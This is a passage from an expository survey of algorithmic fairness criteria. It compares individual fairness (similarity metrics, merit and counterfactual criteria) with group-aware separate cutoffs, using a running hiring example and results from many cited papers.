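Other individual criteria avoid the question of scale. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that a decision-maker never favour a worse applicant over a better one. If f(x) is a person's true expected performance and π(x) their chance of selection, the rule is

π(x) > π(y) only if f(x) > f(y).

People with equal prospects must have equal chances, and no one can have a better chance than someone with better prospects. Joseph and colleagues state that this does not require equal outcomes across groups. If one population is less creditworthy on average, a lender may end up giving it fewer loans. But the lender must not favour an applicant from the other population over a member of this one who is at least as creditworthy.

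If the scores are taken as true prospects, the short-haired woman has two complaints under this criterion. Long-haired applicants with her score got the job, and so did long-haired applicants at 0.4. The ordinary cutoff meets the criterion, which allows a sharp jump in the chance of being hired between 0.4 and 0.6 as long as the better applicants get the higher chance. Dwork's condition forbids that jump, but by itself it allows small reversals. A rule could give applicants at 0.4 a 50 per cent chance and applicants at 0.6 a 30 per cent chance, because their chances differ by no more than their scores do.

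In practice an employer doesn't know f. Joseph and colleagues study a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses among candidates and learns only how the chosen ones perform. Their fair algorithm treats two candidates alike until the evidence separates them. It keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate and chooses at random among those whose ranges overlap with the best one's, directly or through a chain of overlaps.

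This caution slows learning. In the simplest setting, with k options whose average quality never changes, an ordinary algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to k to do reasonably well, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. With ten options, the fair algorithm needs about a hundred times as many rounds, ignoring constants. The slowdown stays manageable when performance is a weighted sum of features. When performance requires several unknown conditions to all be met, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

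Joseph and colleagues assume the options are one applicant from each population, and let f differ between populations. For example, a college might give test scores less weight for wealthy applicants who had tutors. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to large pools of applicants from any number of groups, and shows that an algorithm can satisfy the strictest form of the merit criterion without knowing anyone's group.

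### The same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with themselves. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For a woman with features x, the condition reads as follows, in the form that the survey *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives, with this example's symbols:

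P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = 1 | X = x, A = b) = P(Ŷ_{A←b}(U) = 1 | X = x, A = b).

U stands for background factors that her sex does not influence, and the subscript A←a means setting her sex to male while holding U fixed. Calculating the left-hand side requires a causal model, which describes which characteristics influence others. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses a simple one in which group membership influences a person's features and the features influence the outcome. One infers her background factors from her actual features, changes her sex, and calculates the features she would have had as a man.

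Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a version of the test that needs no causal model. It changes only the protected attribute and leaves every other feature as it was. The group-blind parity rule automatically passes this version because the attribute is not one of its inputs, so the test does not help the short-haired woman.

The full version gives different answers depending on the causal model. In one model, sex influences hair length but not scores, the gap in scores comes from who happened to apply, and a woman whose hair is shorter than most women's would have had short hair as a man. Her male counterpart is then a short-haired man with a score of 0.6, and the parity rule rejects him too, so it has done her no counterfactual wrong. The rule does treat many long-haired women with scores of 0.4 differently from their male counterparts, but in the women's favour, since most of those men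 would have had short hair and been rejected.

Suppose that sex influences scores too, perhaps because women get fewer chances to gain experience. A woman at 0.6 outranks 70 per cent of the women. A man who outranks 70 per cent of the men scores 0.8, and the parity rule accepts men at 0.8 whatever their hair, so rejecting her is unfair. Under this assumption, the ordinary cutoff is also unfair, because it rejects women at 0.4 who would have scored at least 0.6 as men.

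Whether she has a complaint depends on which of these models is chosen, and the employer's records are consistent with both. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that anyone applying the criterion must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Kusner and colleagues accept this burden. They think regulation of fairness should rest on explicit causal models, because purely statistical criteria cannot show how the unfairness arises.

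### Envy within a group

The narrowest individual criterion is the absence of envy within a group, which the group-blind parity rule violates in the hiring example. This criterion supports the short-haired woman's complaint against the long-haired women who were hired with lower scores, but it does not apply to comparisons between her and men. An employer can also satisfy it by levelling down, for example by rejecting everyone below 0.8, in which case the short-haired woman would still lose her place.

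*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) turns a related idea into a method that chooses candidates by their rank within their own group and satisfies demographic parity on average. A woman who scores 0.6 is chosen ahead of a man with the same score because she outranks a larger share of women than he does of men.

The table applies the criteria that need no causal model to four rules from the hiring example.

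| Rule | Accuracy | Similar scores, similar chances | Merit | No envy within a sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.5 | 70% | fails | passes | passes |
| Separate cutoffs for men and women, with parity | 66% | fails | fails | passes |
| Group-blind parity | 64.4% | fails | fails | fails |
| Chance equal to score | 60% | passes | passes | fails |

The lottery fails the envy test because it rejects some women at 0.6 and 0.8 while accepting some at 0.2 and 0.4. An employer can pass all three tests by hiring far more people, for example by accepting everyone at 0.4 or above and 80 per cent of those at 0.2, which would give an accuracy of 53 per cent. So "fairness to individuals" covers several demands that can conflict. The group-blind parity rule fails all three tests.

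### A metric from a regulator

The main practical objection to Dwork's condition is that nobody has the metric it requires. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the assumption that one is available is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They point out that institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and colleges' combinations of grades and test results. Some admissions offices adjust theirs by adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

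Openness is meant to give the metric its authority. Cerbone connects the proposal with the philosopher John Rawls, who considered rules fair if people chose them together, knowing that the same rules would bind everyone. On that reading, applicants who agreed to a metric in advance would have some reason to accept its results.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, report that no state or federal statute or regulation in the United States has put individual fairness into operation. To help fill this gap, they ran an experiment on software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. They reasoned that if a similarity metric is good, people should find it unfair when two defendants it rates as highly similar get opposite predictions.

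Nguyen and colleagues showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but the software had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal histories called the opposite labels fair 54 per cent of the time. The figure was 56 per cent among those who also saw the defendants' race, 58 per cent among those who saw age and 54 per cent among those who saw sex, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude, largely from legal and policy arguments, that a metric should take account of age and sex but ignore race.

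The 54 per cent seems more important than the small differences around it. By the study's own test, people should call such pairs unfair if the metric is good, but more than half of the verdicts called them fair, before participants had seen any demographic features. In one pair, the defendants had the same number of arrests, but one had one previous conviction and the other had two. The metric treated that difference as minor, but many participants may have thought it mattered more.

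### A metric from human judgments

Ilvento proposes learning the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter judges whether Alice is more like Beth or more like Carol, which is fairly easy, and estimates how far apart Alice and Beth are as a number, which is much harder. The method therefore asks for as few numbers as possible.

Ilvento's method starts by choosing one person as a reference point, r. Easy questions are enough to sort everyone else by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people along the sorted list, and the method estimates the rest. It estimates the distance between two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|, which by the triangle inequality never exceeds the true distance. Underestimates are safe because a smaller distance forces the rule to treat two people more alike than the true metric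 would, but they can make the requirement needlessly strict. Two very different people who are equally far from r get an estimated distance of zero, so Ilvento uses several reference points and takes the largest estimate for each pair.

For N people and one reference point, there are roughly N log N easy questions, and the number of hard questions grows only with log N for a fixed precision. The main results assume that the answers are consistent and do not change, and that they come from a single arbiter or from several who always agree. A relaxed version allows some error in the answers.

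People disagree a good deal. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to judge 200 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. Among defendants they themselves considered extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76 per cent and others to none. Wang and colleagues then fitted metrics to the participants' risk ratings. These were clearly better than plain distance between features at predicting which of two defendants was closer to a third, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves.

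One can also enforce the judgments directly, without a metric. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, let people say that two individuals deserve the same treatment, or that one deserves treatment at least as good as the other's. An algorithm then finds the most accurate rule that satisfies these judgments to within a chosen tolerance. In a trial, 43 undergraduates each reviewed 50 pairs of COMPAS defendants and marked the pairs that should receive equal treatment. Their ideas of fairness varied widely, and so did the accuracy lost by satisfying them. A small fraction of the judgments caused most of the conflict with accuracy.

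Recent work has made the mathematics of learning a metric much stronger. Olson and colleagues use only the easy questions and allow the experts to make mistakes. They assume that an expert asked whether i is closer to j or to k will answer k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)])),

so that errors are common when the two distances are nearly equal and rare when they are not. They also assume a Mahalanobis distance, which assigns weights to differences in features and to combinations of those differences. Under these assumptions they prove that their algorithm approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric, using artificial data and real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes. Measured fairness under the learned metric and under the true one differed by less than 1 per cent.

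The experts in these experiments were simulated, however. Olson and colleagues generated a random "true" metric and drew the answers from their own formula. They also had half of all possible questions answered, or roughly 840,000 answers for 120 people. The result shows that the algorithm recovers a metric when one exists. The studies with human participants leave in doubt whether a panel of people has one.

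Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, returned to human participants and separated two questions that a metric usually combines: which defendants are similar, and how large a gap between similar defendants' risk scores is acceptable. Panels of ten annotators judging similarity reached agreement of 0.55 for African-American defendants and 0.51 for white defendants, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on acceptable gaps was lower, at 0.40 among 30 Black respondents and 0.43 among 30 white respondents. The typical Black respondent accepted gaps of up to about 4 percentage points and the typical white respondent up to about 6, but the panels were too small to establish that the two populations differ.

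Enforcing these standards reduced accuracy only slightly. When Shah trained a predictor to the panels' tolerances instead of a looser tolerance of 10 points, the violation rate fell from 22 to 3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent.

Shah also found an even easier way to comply, which should worry supporters of individual fairness. Shrinking every score towards 0.5 narrows all the gaps. When the scores were shrunk to a tenth of their original spread, there were no violations and every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same, but the scores became much less informative. An employer could do the same to the short-haired woman's score and still reject her. The requirement therefore has to apply to people's chances of getting the job, as in Dwork's definition, and not merely to the scores behind the decision.

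### A metric from data

Olson and colleagues describe deriving a metric from observed data alone as mathematically ill-posed, because the data do not determine which differences ought to count. Methods that learn from data therefore bring in some outside judgment. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) offers two such methods. The first starts from groups of people already known to be comparable, finds how their features still vary, and makes the metric ignore that variation. Given groups of equally capable applicants with different hair, for example, the metric would learn to disregard hair. The second starts from pairs of people labelled comparable or not. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people in which similarity is known for only some pairs.

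Comparisons across groups are the hardest to obtain. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could build much of the metric within a single group, but that comparing members of different groups may take human insight and knowledge of the field. In the reduced-utility example, someone has to know that an engineering degree in one group corresponds to a finance degree in the other. Shah's panels compared defendants only within each population, which Shah notes would, on its own, permit a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in the other.

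## The view that the decision rule should use group membership openly

The employer in the hiring example wanted equal hiring rates and a rule that did not use an applicant's sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that the second requirement caused the harm. An employer that wants to hire more women can lower the cutoff for women. It then has no reason to consider hair length, and the short-haired woman with a score of 0.6 is still hired.

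### Why separate cutoffs are the most accurate

Lipton and colleagues prove that per-group thresholds are the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity or a p-% rule. The proof starts with any rule that satisfies parity. If the rule rejects one woman while accepting another with a lower score, swapping the two decisions raises the expected number of correct decisions. Parity still holds because the women's acceptance rate stays the same. Repeating such swaps until no such pair remains among the women or among the men produces a rule that accepts the highest-scoring women and the highest-scoring men. This amounts to one cutoff for each sex, with a lottery among people exactly at the cutoff if necessary.

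The swaps never change either group's acceptance rate, so the argument works for any requirement that depends only on those rates. It also applies when the starting rule is group-blind. Separate cutoffs for each sex that keep the same acceptance rates are at least as accurate as the group-blind rule, which can match their accuracy only if it already accepts the top scorers of each sex.

Once the rule knows an applicant's sex, the earlier formula for the group-blind rule gives the best cutoffs:

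t_a = c + κ/p_a and t_b = c − κ/p_b.

When the two groups are the same size, their cutoffs move the same distance in opposite directions. Otherwise the smaller group's cutoff moves further, because one extra hire from that group closes more of the gap.

A reviewer of the paper complained that the theory follows almost directly from an earlier result. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies how judges decide which defendants to detain before trial. It shows that, under several definitions of fairness, the rule that best protects public safety detains defendants above a risk threshold that differs by race. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule uses the same threshold for everyone.

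Later work has extended the result. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) covers decisions with more than two outcomes, such as hire, interview or reject, using a correction for each combination of outcome and group. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) choose at random between sets of group cutoffs to approximately satisfy several group criteria at once. On data about reoffending and income, their method changed few decisions, and its loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible.

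### The hiring example with separate cutoffs

In the hiring example, the cutoffs are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The employer accepts everyone above their cutoff, a third of the men at 0.6 and two thirds of the women at 0.4. Half of each sex gets a job. The same comparison is possible for the looser requirements:

| Requirement | Accuracy, group-blind | Accuracy, separate cutoffs | Women who lose a place, group-blind | Women who lose a place, separate cutoffs |
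|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% rule | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.4% | none |
| Equal opportunity | 65.3% | 66.7% | 2.7% | none |
| Demographic parity | 64.4% | 66% | 4% | none |

Under the 80% rule no man loses a place either, because the best rule closes the whole gap by hiring more women.

Separate cutoffs still leave some women worse off. Out of 1,000 women, 240 have long hair and a score of 0.4, and the group-blind parity rule hires all 240. With separate cutoffs, 80 of them are not hired, and their places go to 40 short-haired women with a score of 0.6 and 40 short-haired women with a score of 0.4.

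Lipton and colleagues claim three advantages for separate cutoffs besides accuracy. One is that they preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place to a woman with a lower score.

The second is that the employer can add a guarantee that the policy will harm no member of the disadvantaged group. The best cutoffs under demographic parity already meet this guarantee, since they only lower the cutoff for women. A group-blind rule cannot protect women alone, because if it protects the short-haired women at 0.6, it must also protect the short-haired men at 0.6, and there are six times as many of them. An employer could extend the guarantee to men by leaving their cutoff at 0.5 and hiring 70 per cent of the women too, which means accepting every woman at 0.4 or above and a quarter of those at 0.2. Accuracy would be 64 per cent, slightly below that of the group-blind parity rule,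 and the employer would have to hire 40 per cent more people.

The third advantage is that people can see the policy, because it consists of two cutoffs that an employer can publish and critics can dispute. In the group-blind version, the preference for women lies in the weights on hair length and other features, and even the employer may not know how large it is or whom it disadvantages. The drawback of the open policy is that US law restricts separate cutoffs in hiring. One reviewer suggested that group-blind rules might be the best available option where the law permits them but forbids separate cutoffs.

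The first advantage depends on which group criterion the employer adopts. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) studies a requirement that the people accepted from each group succeed at the same rate. The best rule still has a threshold for each group, but sometimes it accepts the people below the threshold instead of those above it. Suppose 80 per cent of one group's applicants would do the job well, while even the best applicants from the other group would succeed only 70 per cent of the time. An employer that hires from both groups must then turn away some of the first group's strongest candidates to bring that group's success rate down to 70 per cent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds the matching requirement for rejected applicants and finds that the best rule then treats people unfairly within every group but one.

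### Five public datasets

The proof assumes that the employer knows everyone's true score. Real classifiers have to estimate scores from data, so separate cutoffs could do worse in practice than a group-blind method. Lipton and colleagues tested this on five public datasets, covering income, marketing, credit, employee turnover, and customer turnover. They trained an ordinary classifier and then chose a separate cutoff for each group. This gave a better combination of accuracy and parity than a group-blind method.

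A lender can narrow the gap in approval rates without accepting more women. If it approves 25 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, for example, it can satisfy the 80% rule by cutting the men's rate to 10 per cent and leaving the women's rate unchanged.

### Networks that work out the group for themselves

Hair length was the only proxy available in the simulation. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that modern neural networks also reach parity by guessing people's sex, even though they have far richer inputs.

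Researchers trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities to judge attributes such as whether the person is smiling. They required each network to satisfy demographic parity with respect to a second, protected attribute, such as sex or youth, and varied how strongly training enforced it. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. Stricter parity went with easier recovery in 71 of 72 attribute pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to judge attractiveness with parity between men and women, the simple classifier recovered sex with up to 98 per cent accuracy, more than 8 percentage points better than without the parity requirement.

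This alone does not prove that the networks used what they encoded. Lohaus and colleagues therefore built a second kind of network that openly estimates two things from the photograph: f(x), which measures the attribute in question, and g(x), which measures the person's apparent sex. It decides by the sign of

f(x) + a₁ g(x) + a₂,

where a₁ sets how much apparent sex counts. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this open rule reproduced the decisions of a parity-trained network about as well as retraining that network from a new random start did. The researchers could then replace each person's g(x) with a typical value for the other sex and see what happened. For the fairest networks, up to 30 per cent of people received a different decision. Retraining alone changed about 7 per cent.

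Where parity required only a small correction, the effect of swapping apparent sex was too small to distinguish from random variation in training. Lohaus and colleagues also do not expect the finding to hold for methods that try to erase all information about the group from a network's internal layers, though those methods usually lose more accuracy.

A network that identifies sex correctly 98 per cent of the time comes close to applying separate cutoffs, so few women should lose out as the short-haired woman did. The harm would fall mainly on women the network misclassifies as men. An open rule would apply the women's cutoff to them too.

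### A separate model for each group

Separate cutoffs on a shared score work well only if the score means the same thing in each group. A feature can predict a good outcome in one group and a bad one in another, as a finance degree did in the earlier example of two cultures that steer their talented students toward different fields. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, proposed training a separate classifier for each group.

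*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) illustrates the gain from using group membership with two groups in which the same symptoms have opposite meanings. A separate model for each group misclassifies 33 per cent of people. A single model fits whichever group supplied slightly more of the data, so it misclassifies 33 per cent of that group and 67 per cent of the other. If a designer forces the single model to be equally accurate in both groups, it misclassifies half of each.

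Their proposal lets a model use sensitive attributes only if every group benefits. Let R_z(h) be the error rate of model h in group z, let h_z be the model assigned to that group, and let h₀ be a pooled model that ignores group membership. The two conditions are

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀), which they call rationality, and

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_w) for every other group w, which they call envy-freeness.

This envy is between groups, unlike the envy within a group discussed earlier. Both conditions concern averages, so a group can prefer its own model even if that model makes new mistakes about some of its members. The conditions also assume that people want accurate predictions, which is usually true of patients, but job applicants want to be hired. Ustun and colleagues mainly have medicine in mind and consider parity suitable for hiring.

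Their method divides people by one attribute after another, such as sex and then age, and trains a model for each resulting group. It then discards any division that violates the two conditions on data held back for testing. On five datasets, the method's main version produced no statistically significant violations, while training a standard model for every combination of attributes produced five. The largest benefit was in diagnosing sleep apnoea, where accuracy for one group rose by 30.8 points.

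### Equal scores, different cutoffs

Separate cutoffs treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. In the hiring example, a woman who scores 0.6 is certain to get a job, while a man with the same score has a one-in-three chance. A woman who scores 0.4 also has a better chance than he does. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that it is often better to hold everyone to a single standard based on the most accurate estimate of risk available.

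Defenders of separate cutoffs can reply that this objection applies to parity itself. The group-blind parity rule also treats applicants with equal scores differently, depending on their hair. When one group has higher scores, any sensible rule that equalises the rates has to favour some people over others with the same score. The objection therefore applies to both methods, so someone who wants parity can't use it to defend hiding group membership.

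Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that a single cutoff is sometimes wrong. A lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time, and a college might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students.

They also support using group membership to estimate the score. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, reoffended less than half the time. Men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women at seven were about as risky as men at five, and a similar difference appeared across the range of scores. A judge who applied one cutoff to these scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men. For this reason, Wisconsin uses different risk tools for men and women. So people who disagree about separate cutoffs can agree that hiding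 sex from the software may harm women.

### Applicants near the cutoff

Two thirds of the men at 0.6 lose their places under separate cutoffs. They are the men closest to the old cutoff, and they lose out because of a gap they may have done nothing to create. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) offer a way to measure this kind of harm in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*. They also point out that the people harmed may belong to another disadvantaged group. For example, parity between races can harm women of the advantaged race.

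The name comes from economics, where a marginal applicant is one right at the cutoff. Acceptance and error rates also count everyone far from the cutoff, so they can differ between groups even when all applicants face the same standard. Forcing the rates to match then means departing from that standard. Biswas and colleagues define a classifier's infra-marginality as the size of the departure:

η = E|C(x) − f(x)|,

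where C(x) is the classifier's decision and f(x) is the decision that a single cutoff on the true score would give. Both are 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so η is the share of people whose decision differs.

They found that giving more weight to a group criterion raised η, both in simulated data and in real data on income and medical spending. They also proved that η differs from the classifier's error rate by at most δ, the average distance between people's true scores and their single-cutoff decisions. They concluded that high accuracy leads to low infra-marginality. That holds when most true scores are near 0 or 1, but otherwise the guarantee is weak. In the hiring example δ is 0.3, so at an accuracy of 66 per cent the bound allows any η between 4 and 64 per cent.

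The example's figures support using group membership openly. Separate cutoffs change 20 per cent of the ordinary rule's decisions, while the group-blind parity rule changes 28 per cent. No rule that satisfies parity could change fewer than 20 per cent, because men's and women's selection rates differ by 40 percentage points under the ordinary rule. Fewer men also lose their places under separate cutoffs, at 200 in every 1,000 compared with 240 under the group-blind parity rule.

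In other settings, equalising rates between groups does serious harm, even when a rule does so openly. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) discusses screening for diabetes, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. Screening everyone above that threshold would cover about 85 per cent of people, with different rates for different racial and ethnic groups. A health service could equalise the rates by screening the riskiest 85 per cent of each group. This would keep the order of risk within each group, but in the groups most at risk, where more than 85 per cent of people exceed the threshold, some would go without a test they ought to have.

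### Missing and unreliable group data

An organisation can use a group-aware rule only if it knows each applicant's group when it decides. Many organisations do not collect this information, and privacy rules may require organisations to remove it. Where applicants report their own group, separate cutoffs also give some of them a reason to lie. For example, a man with a score of 0.6 would be certain to get the job if he said he was a woman.

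The open network of Lohaus and colleagues estimates the missing attribute, which works well for sex in photographs but in the hiring example would mean going back to hair length. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, instead use a method that learns how to divide people into groups and trains a model for each, aiming to satisfy the rationality and envy-freeness conditions. It was more accurate than a single pooled model on all five real datasets they tried. But its guarantees apply to the groups it finds, which may not match women or any other group the designer wanted to protect.

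Small groups pose a further problem, because a model trained on few people can be worse than one trained on everybody. Ustun and colleagues show that the data needed to guarantee a benefit grows with the inverse square of its size, so confirming a benefit half as large takes about four times as many people. Cai and colleagues also divided each of five datasets by one protected attribute and trained a separate model on each part. Together, the separate models were less accurate than the pooled model on all five datasets. On German credit records, which cover only 1,000 people, dividing by sex reduced accuracy from 70.7 to 65.9 per cent.

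Medical images show the same pattern. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often software ranks a patient with a disease above one without it. For glaucoma, where the data included nearly equal numbers of men and women, using a separate classifier for each group raised the figure from 81.6 to 84.4 per cent. For skin disease, where the groups were less balanced, the figure fell from 84.1 to 83.6 per cent.

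The proposed remedy is to test each group's own model on held-back data and use the pooled model wherever it does better. In the experiments, every group's average performance was at least as good as with the pooled model. One version of the method also tries to narrow the gap between groups, sometimes by withholding an improvement. In one glaucoma trial, it gave the better-served group the pooled model, which scored 82.0, although that group's own model scored 83.1. This shrank the gap from about 1 point to 0.15 without helping the other group.

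Separate cutoffs on a pooled score need much less data than separate models, because the designer estimates only one extra number per group. But they preserve any errors in the score. In the screening example of Okati and colleagues, the minority candidates with the lower score were better qualified than those with the higher score, and no minority cutoff could accept them first. Correcting the order requires a new score for the minority, which is usually the group with the least data.

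## The view that individual criteria cannot replace group criteria

A similarity metric based on scores preserves any errors in those scores, which is also a weakness of separate cutoffs on a shared score. Partly for this reason, several philosophers and computer scientists conclude that individual fairness cannot replace group criteria. They can accept that the employer wronged the short-haired woman, but they doubt that a similarity metric explains the wrong or would reliably prevent it.

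Some of their arguments show that a rule can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair, so individual fairness is not sufficient for fairness. Others are meant to show that a fair rule can treat similar people differently, which would mean that individual fairness is not necessary either.

### Two assumptions about the records

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know from what it can record. For example, an employer wants to know how well applicants understand the job but records their years of experience. The paper describes two assumptions about how such records relate to the truth.

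**"What you see is what you get"** is the assumption that the records are accurate enough to compare people. If d(p, q) is the true distance between two people for the task and d̂(p, q) is the distance between their records, it holds that

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε for every pair p and q, where ε is small.

**"We're all equal"** is the assumption that the groups have almost the same distribution of true ability:

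W(G₁, G₂) < ε.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. For the recorded scores in the hiring example, W is 0.2, and someone who assumes equal ability attributes nearly all of that to distortion. Some people who make this assumption believe the groups are equal. Others accept that the groups differ today, but blame circumstances such as poor schools and think decisions should disregard the difference.

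Friedler and colleagues prove that individual criteria work under the first assumption and group criteria under the second. A rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly if the records are accurate, but if they are distorted against one group, the rule carries the distortion into its decisions. In the hiring example, the lottery that sets each applicant's chance equal to their score leaves a gap of 20 points between men and women, all of which is error if women are as able as men.

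The example has so far assumed that the scores are accurate. Suppose instead that women are as able as men, that the men's scores are accurate, and that the records lowered the women's scores without changing their order. The short-haired woman's true score is then 0.8, the score of a man who ranks as high among men as she does among women. The last two columns of the table show the decisions that would result from a cutoff of 0.5 on true scores.

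| Applicant | Group-blind parity rule | If the scores are accurate | If women are as able as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haired woman at 0.6 | reject | accept (true score 0.6) | accept (0.8) |
| Long-haired woman at 0.4 | accept | reject (0.4) | accept (0.6 or 0.8) |
| Short-haired woman at 0.4 | reject | reject (0.4) | accept (0.6 or 0.8) |
| Short-haired man at 0.6 | reject | accept (0.6) | accept (0.6) |

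The short-haired woman should get the job in both cases, but the employer makes a different mistake in each. If the scores are accurate, the mistake was to demand parity. Going back to the ordinary rule would correct it, and the short-haired men who scored 0.6 have the same complaint as she does. If women are as able as men, demanding parity was reasonable, but pursuing it through hair length was a mistake. Going back to the ordinary rule would then give her the job but deny one to every woman who scored 0.4.

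The second assumption also raises the question of which qualified applicants should be turned away when there are too few jobs. If women are as able as men, 70 per cent of each sex clear the cutoff, but the employer hires only half of all applicants. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ordinary rule turns away 400 qualified women and no qualified men, while separate cutoffs turn away 200 qualified applicants of each sex.

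A defender of individual fairness can accept all this and still object to what happened to the short-haired woman. Friedler and colleagues' theorem protects women only as a group. They measure discrimination by comparing whole distributions of decisions, so their measure is the same whichever 500 of the 1,000 women get jobs, even if she is not one of them.

### Whether the two families conflict

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that people who appear to disagree about individual and group criteria usually disagree about what caused the gap between groups and who should bear its effects. Both kinds of criteria can express the same principles, including consistency, Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, and luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be worse off than others only through their own choices, not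 bad luck.

Suppose a college concludes that unjust obstacles cost applicants from one group about 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. It could admit equal shares of both groups. It could also adjust its similarity metric, so that an applicant from that group with 1500 points counts as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If the college decides instead that the gap reflects applicants' own choices, it could compare raw scores. Or it could adopt equal calibration, a group criterion under which a given score must mean the same chance of success in both groups. Binns pairs the criteria like this:

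| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust conditions | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

The serious disagreement is between the two rows. Binns also describes a bank whose clerks gave men more time to repay, so women's records show more late payments. If the bank corrects for this, a man may lose a loan to a woman with a worse record, whether the bank adjusts its metric or equalises approval rates. Binns thinks the man has no grounds for complaint unless he disputes the bank's account of how the records came about.

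This answers the man well, but it doesn't help the short-haired woman. Her complaint is partly against long-haired women with the same score. Any adjustment for sex raises their scores and hers by the same amount, so the distance between their scores remains zero. The group-blind parity rule therefore satisfies demographic parity but violates both of the individual criteria in the table. Binns is right that the principles are compatible, because an employer could satisfy both criteria in the second row by giving each applicant a chance equal to their rank within their own sex. But Binns also says that a college that blames unjust conditions could equally well choose either criterion in that row, and the short-haired woman's case shows that the two are not interchangeable.

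### Unfair rules that treat similar people similarly

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives four arguments against defining fairness as similar treatment, as some researchers do. The simplest is that a rule can treat everyone alike and treat them all badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the condition under any metric, because no two applicants get different results. Raising every defendant's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount can also satisfy it. In both cases, people can reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

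One reply is that these people suffer some wrong other than unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, define fairness as comparative. A university that rejects someone who later graduates with distinction elsewhere may only have misjudged the applicant. The charge of unfairness is more convincing if the university accepted a friend with lower grades from the same school. Fleisher responds that the rejected applicants would be right to complain of unfairness, and that a narrower meaning would make individual fairness less relevant to whether software is ethical. The choice of word hardly matters to an employer, because the condition permits unacceptable decisions either way.

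Another reply is that Dwork and colleagues require the firm to minimise its losses as well as meet the condition, so a firm that needs staff will not reject everybody. This doesn't protect defendants, however, if the court loses little by overestimating their risk.

The condition also permits harm aimed at particular people. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, describes a way of folding a scale of scores between two points a and b:

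φ(x) = x if x < a,

φ(x) = 2a − x if a ≤ x ≤ b,

φ(x) = x − 2(b − a) if x > b.

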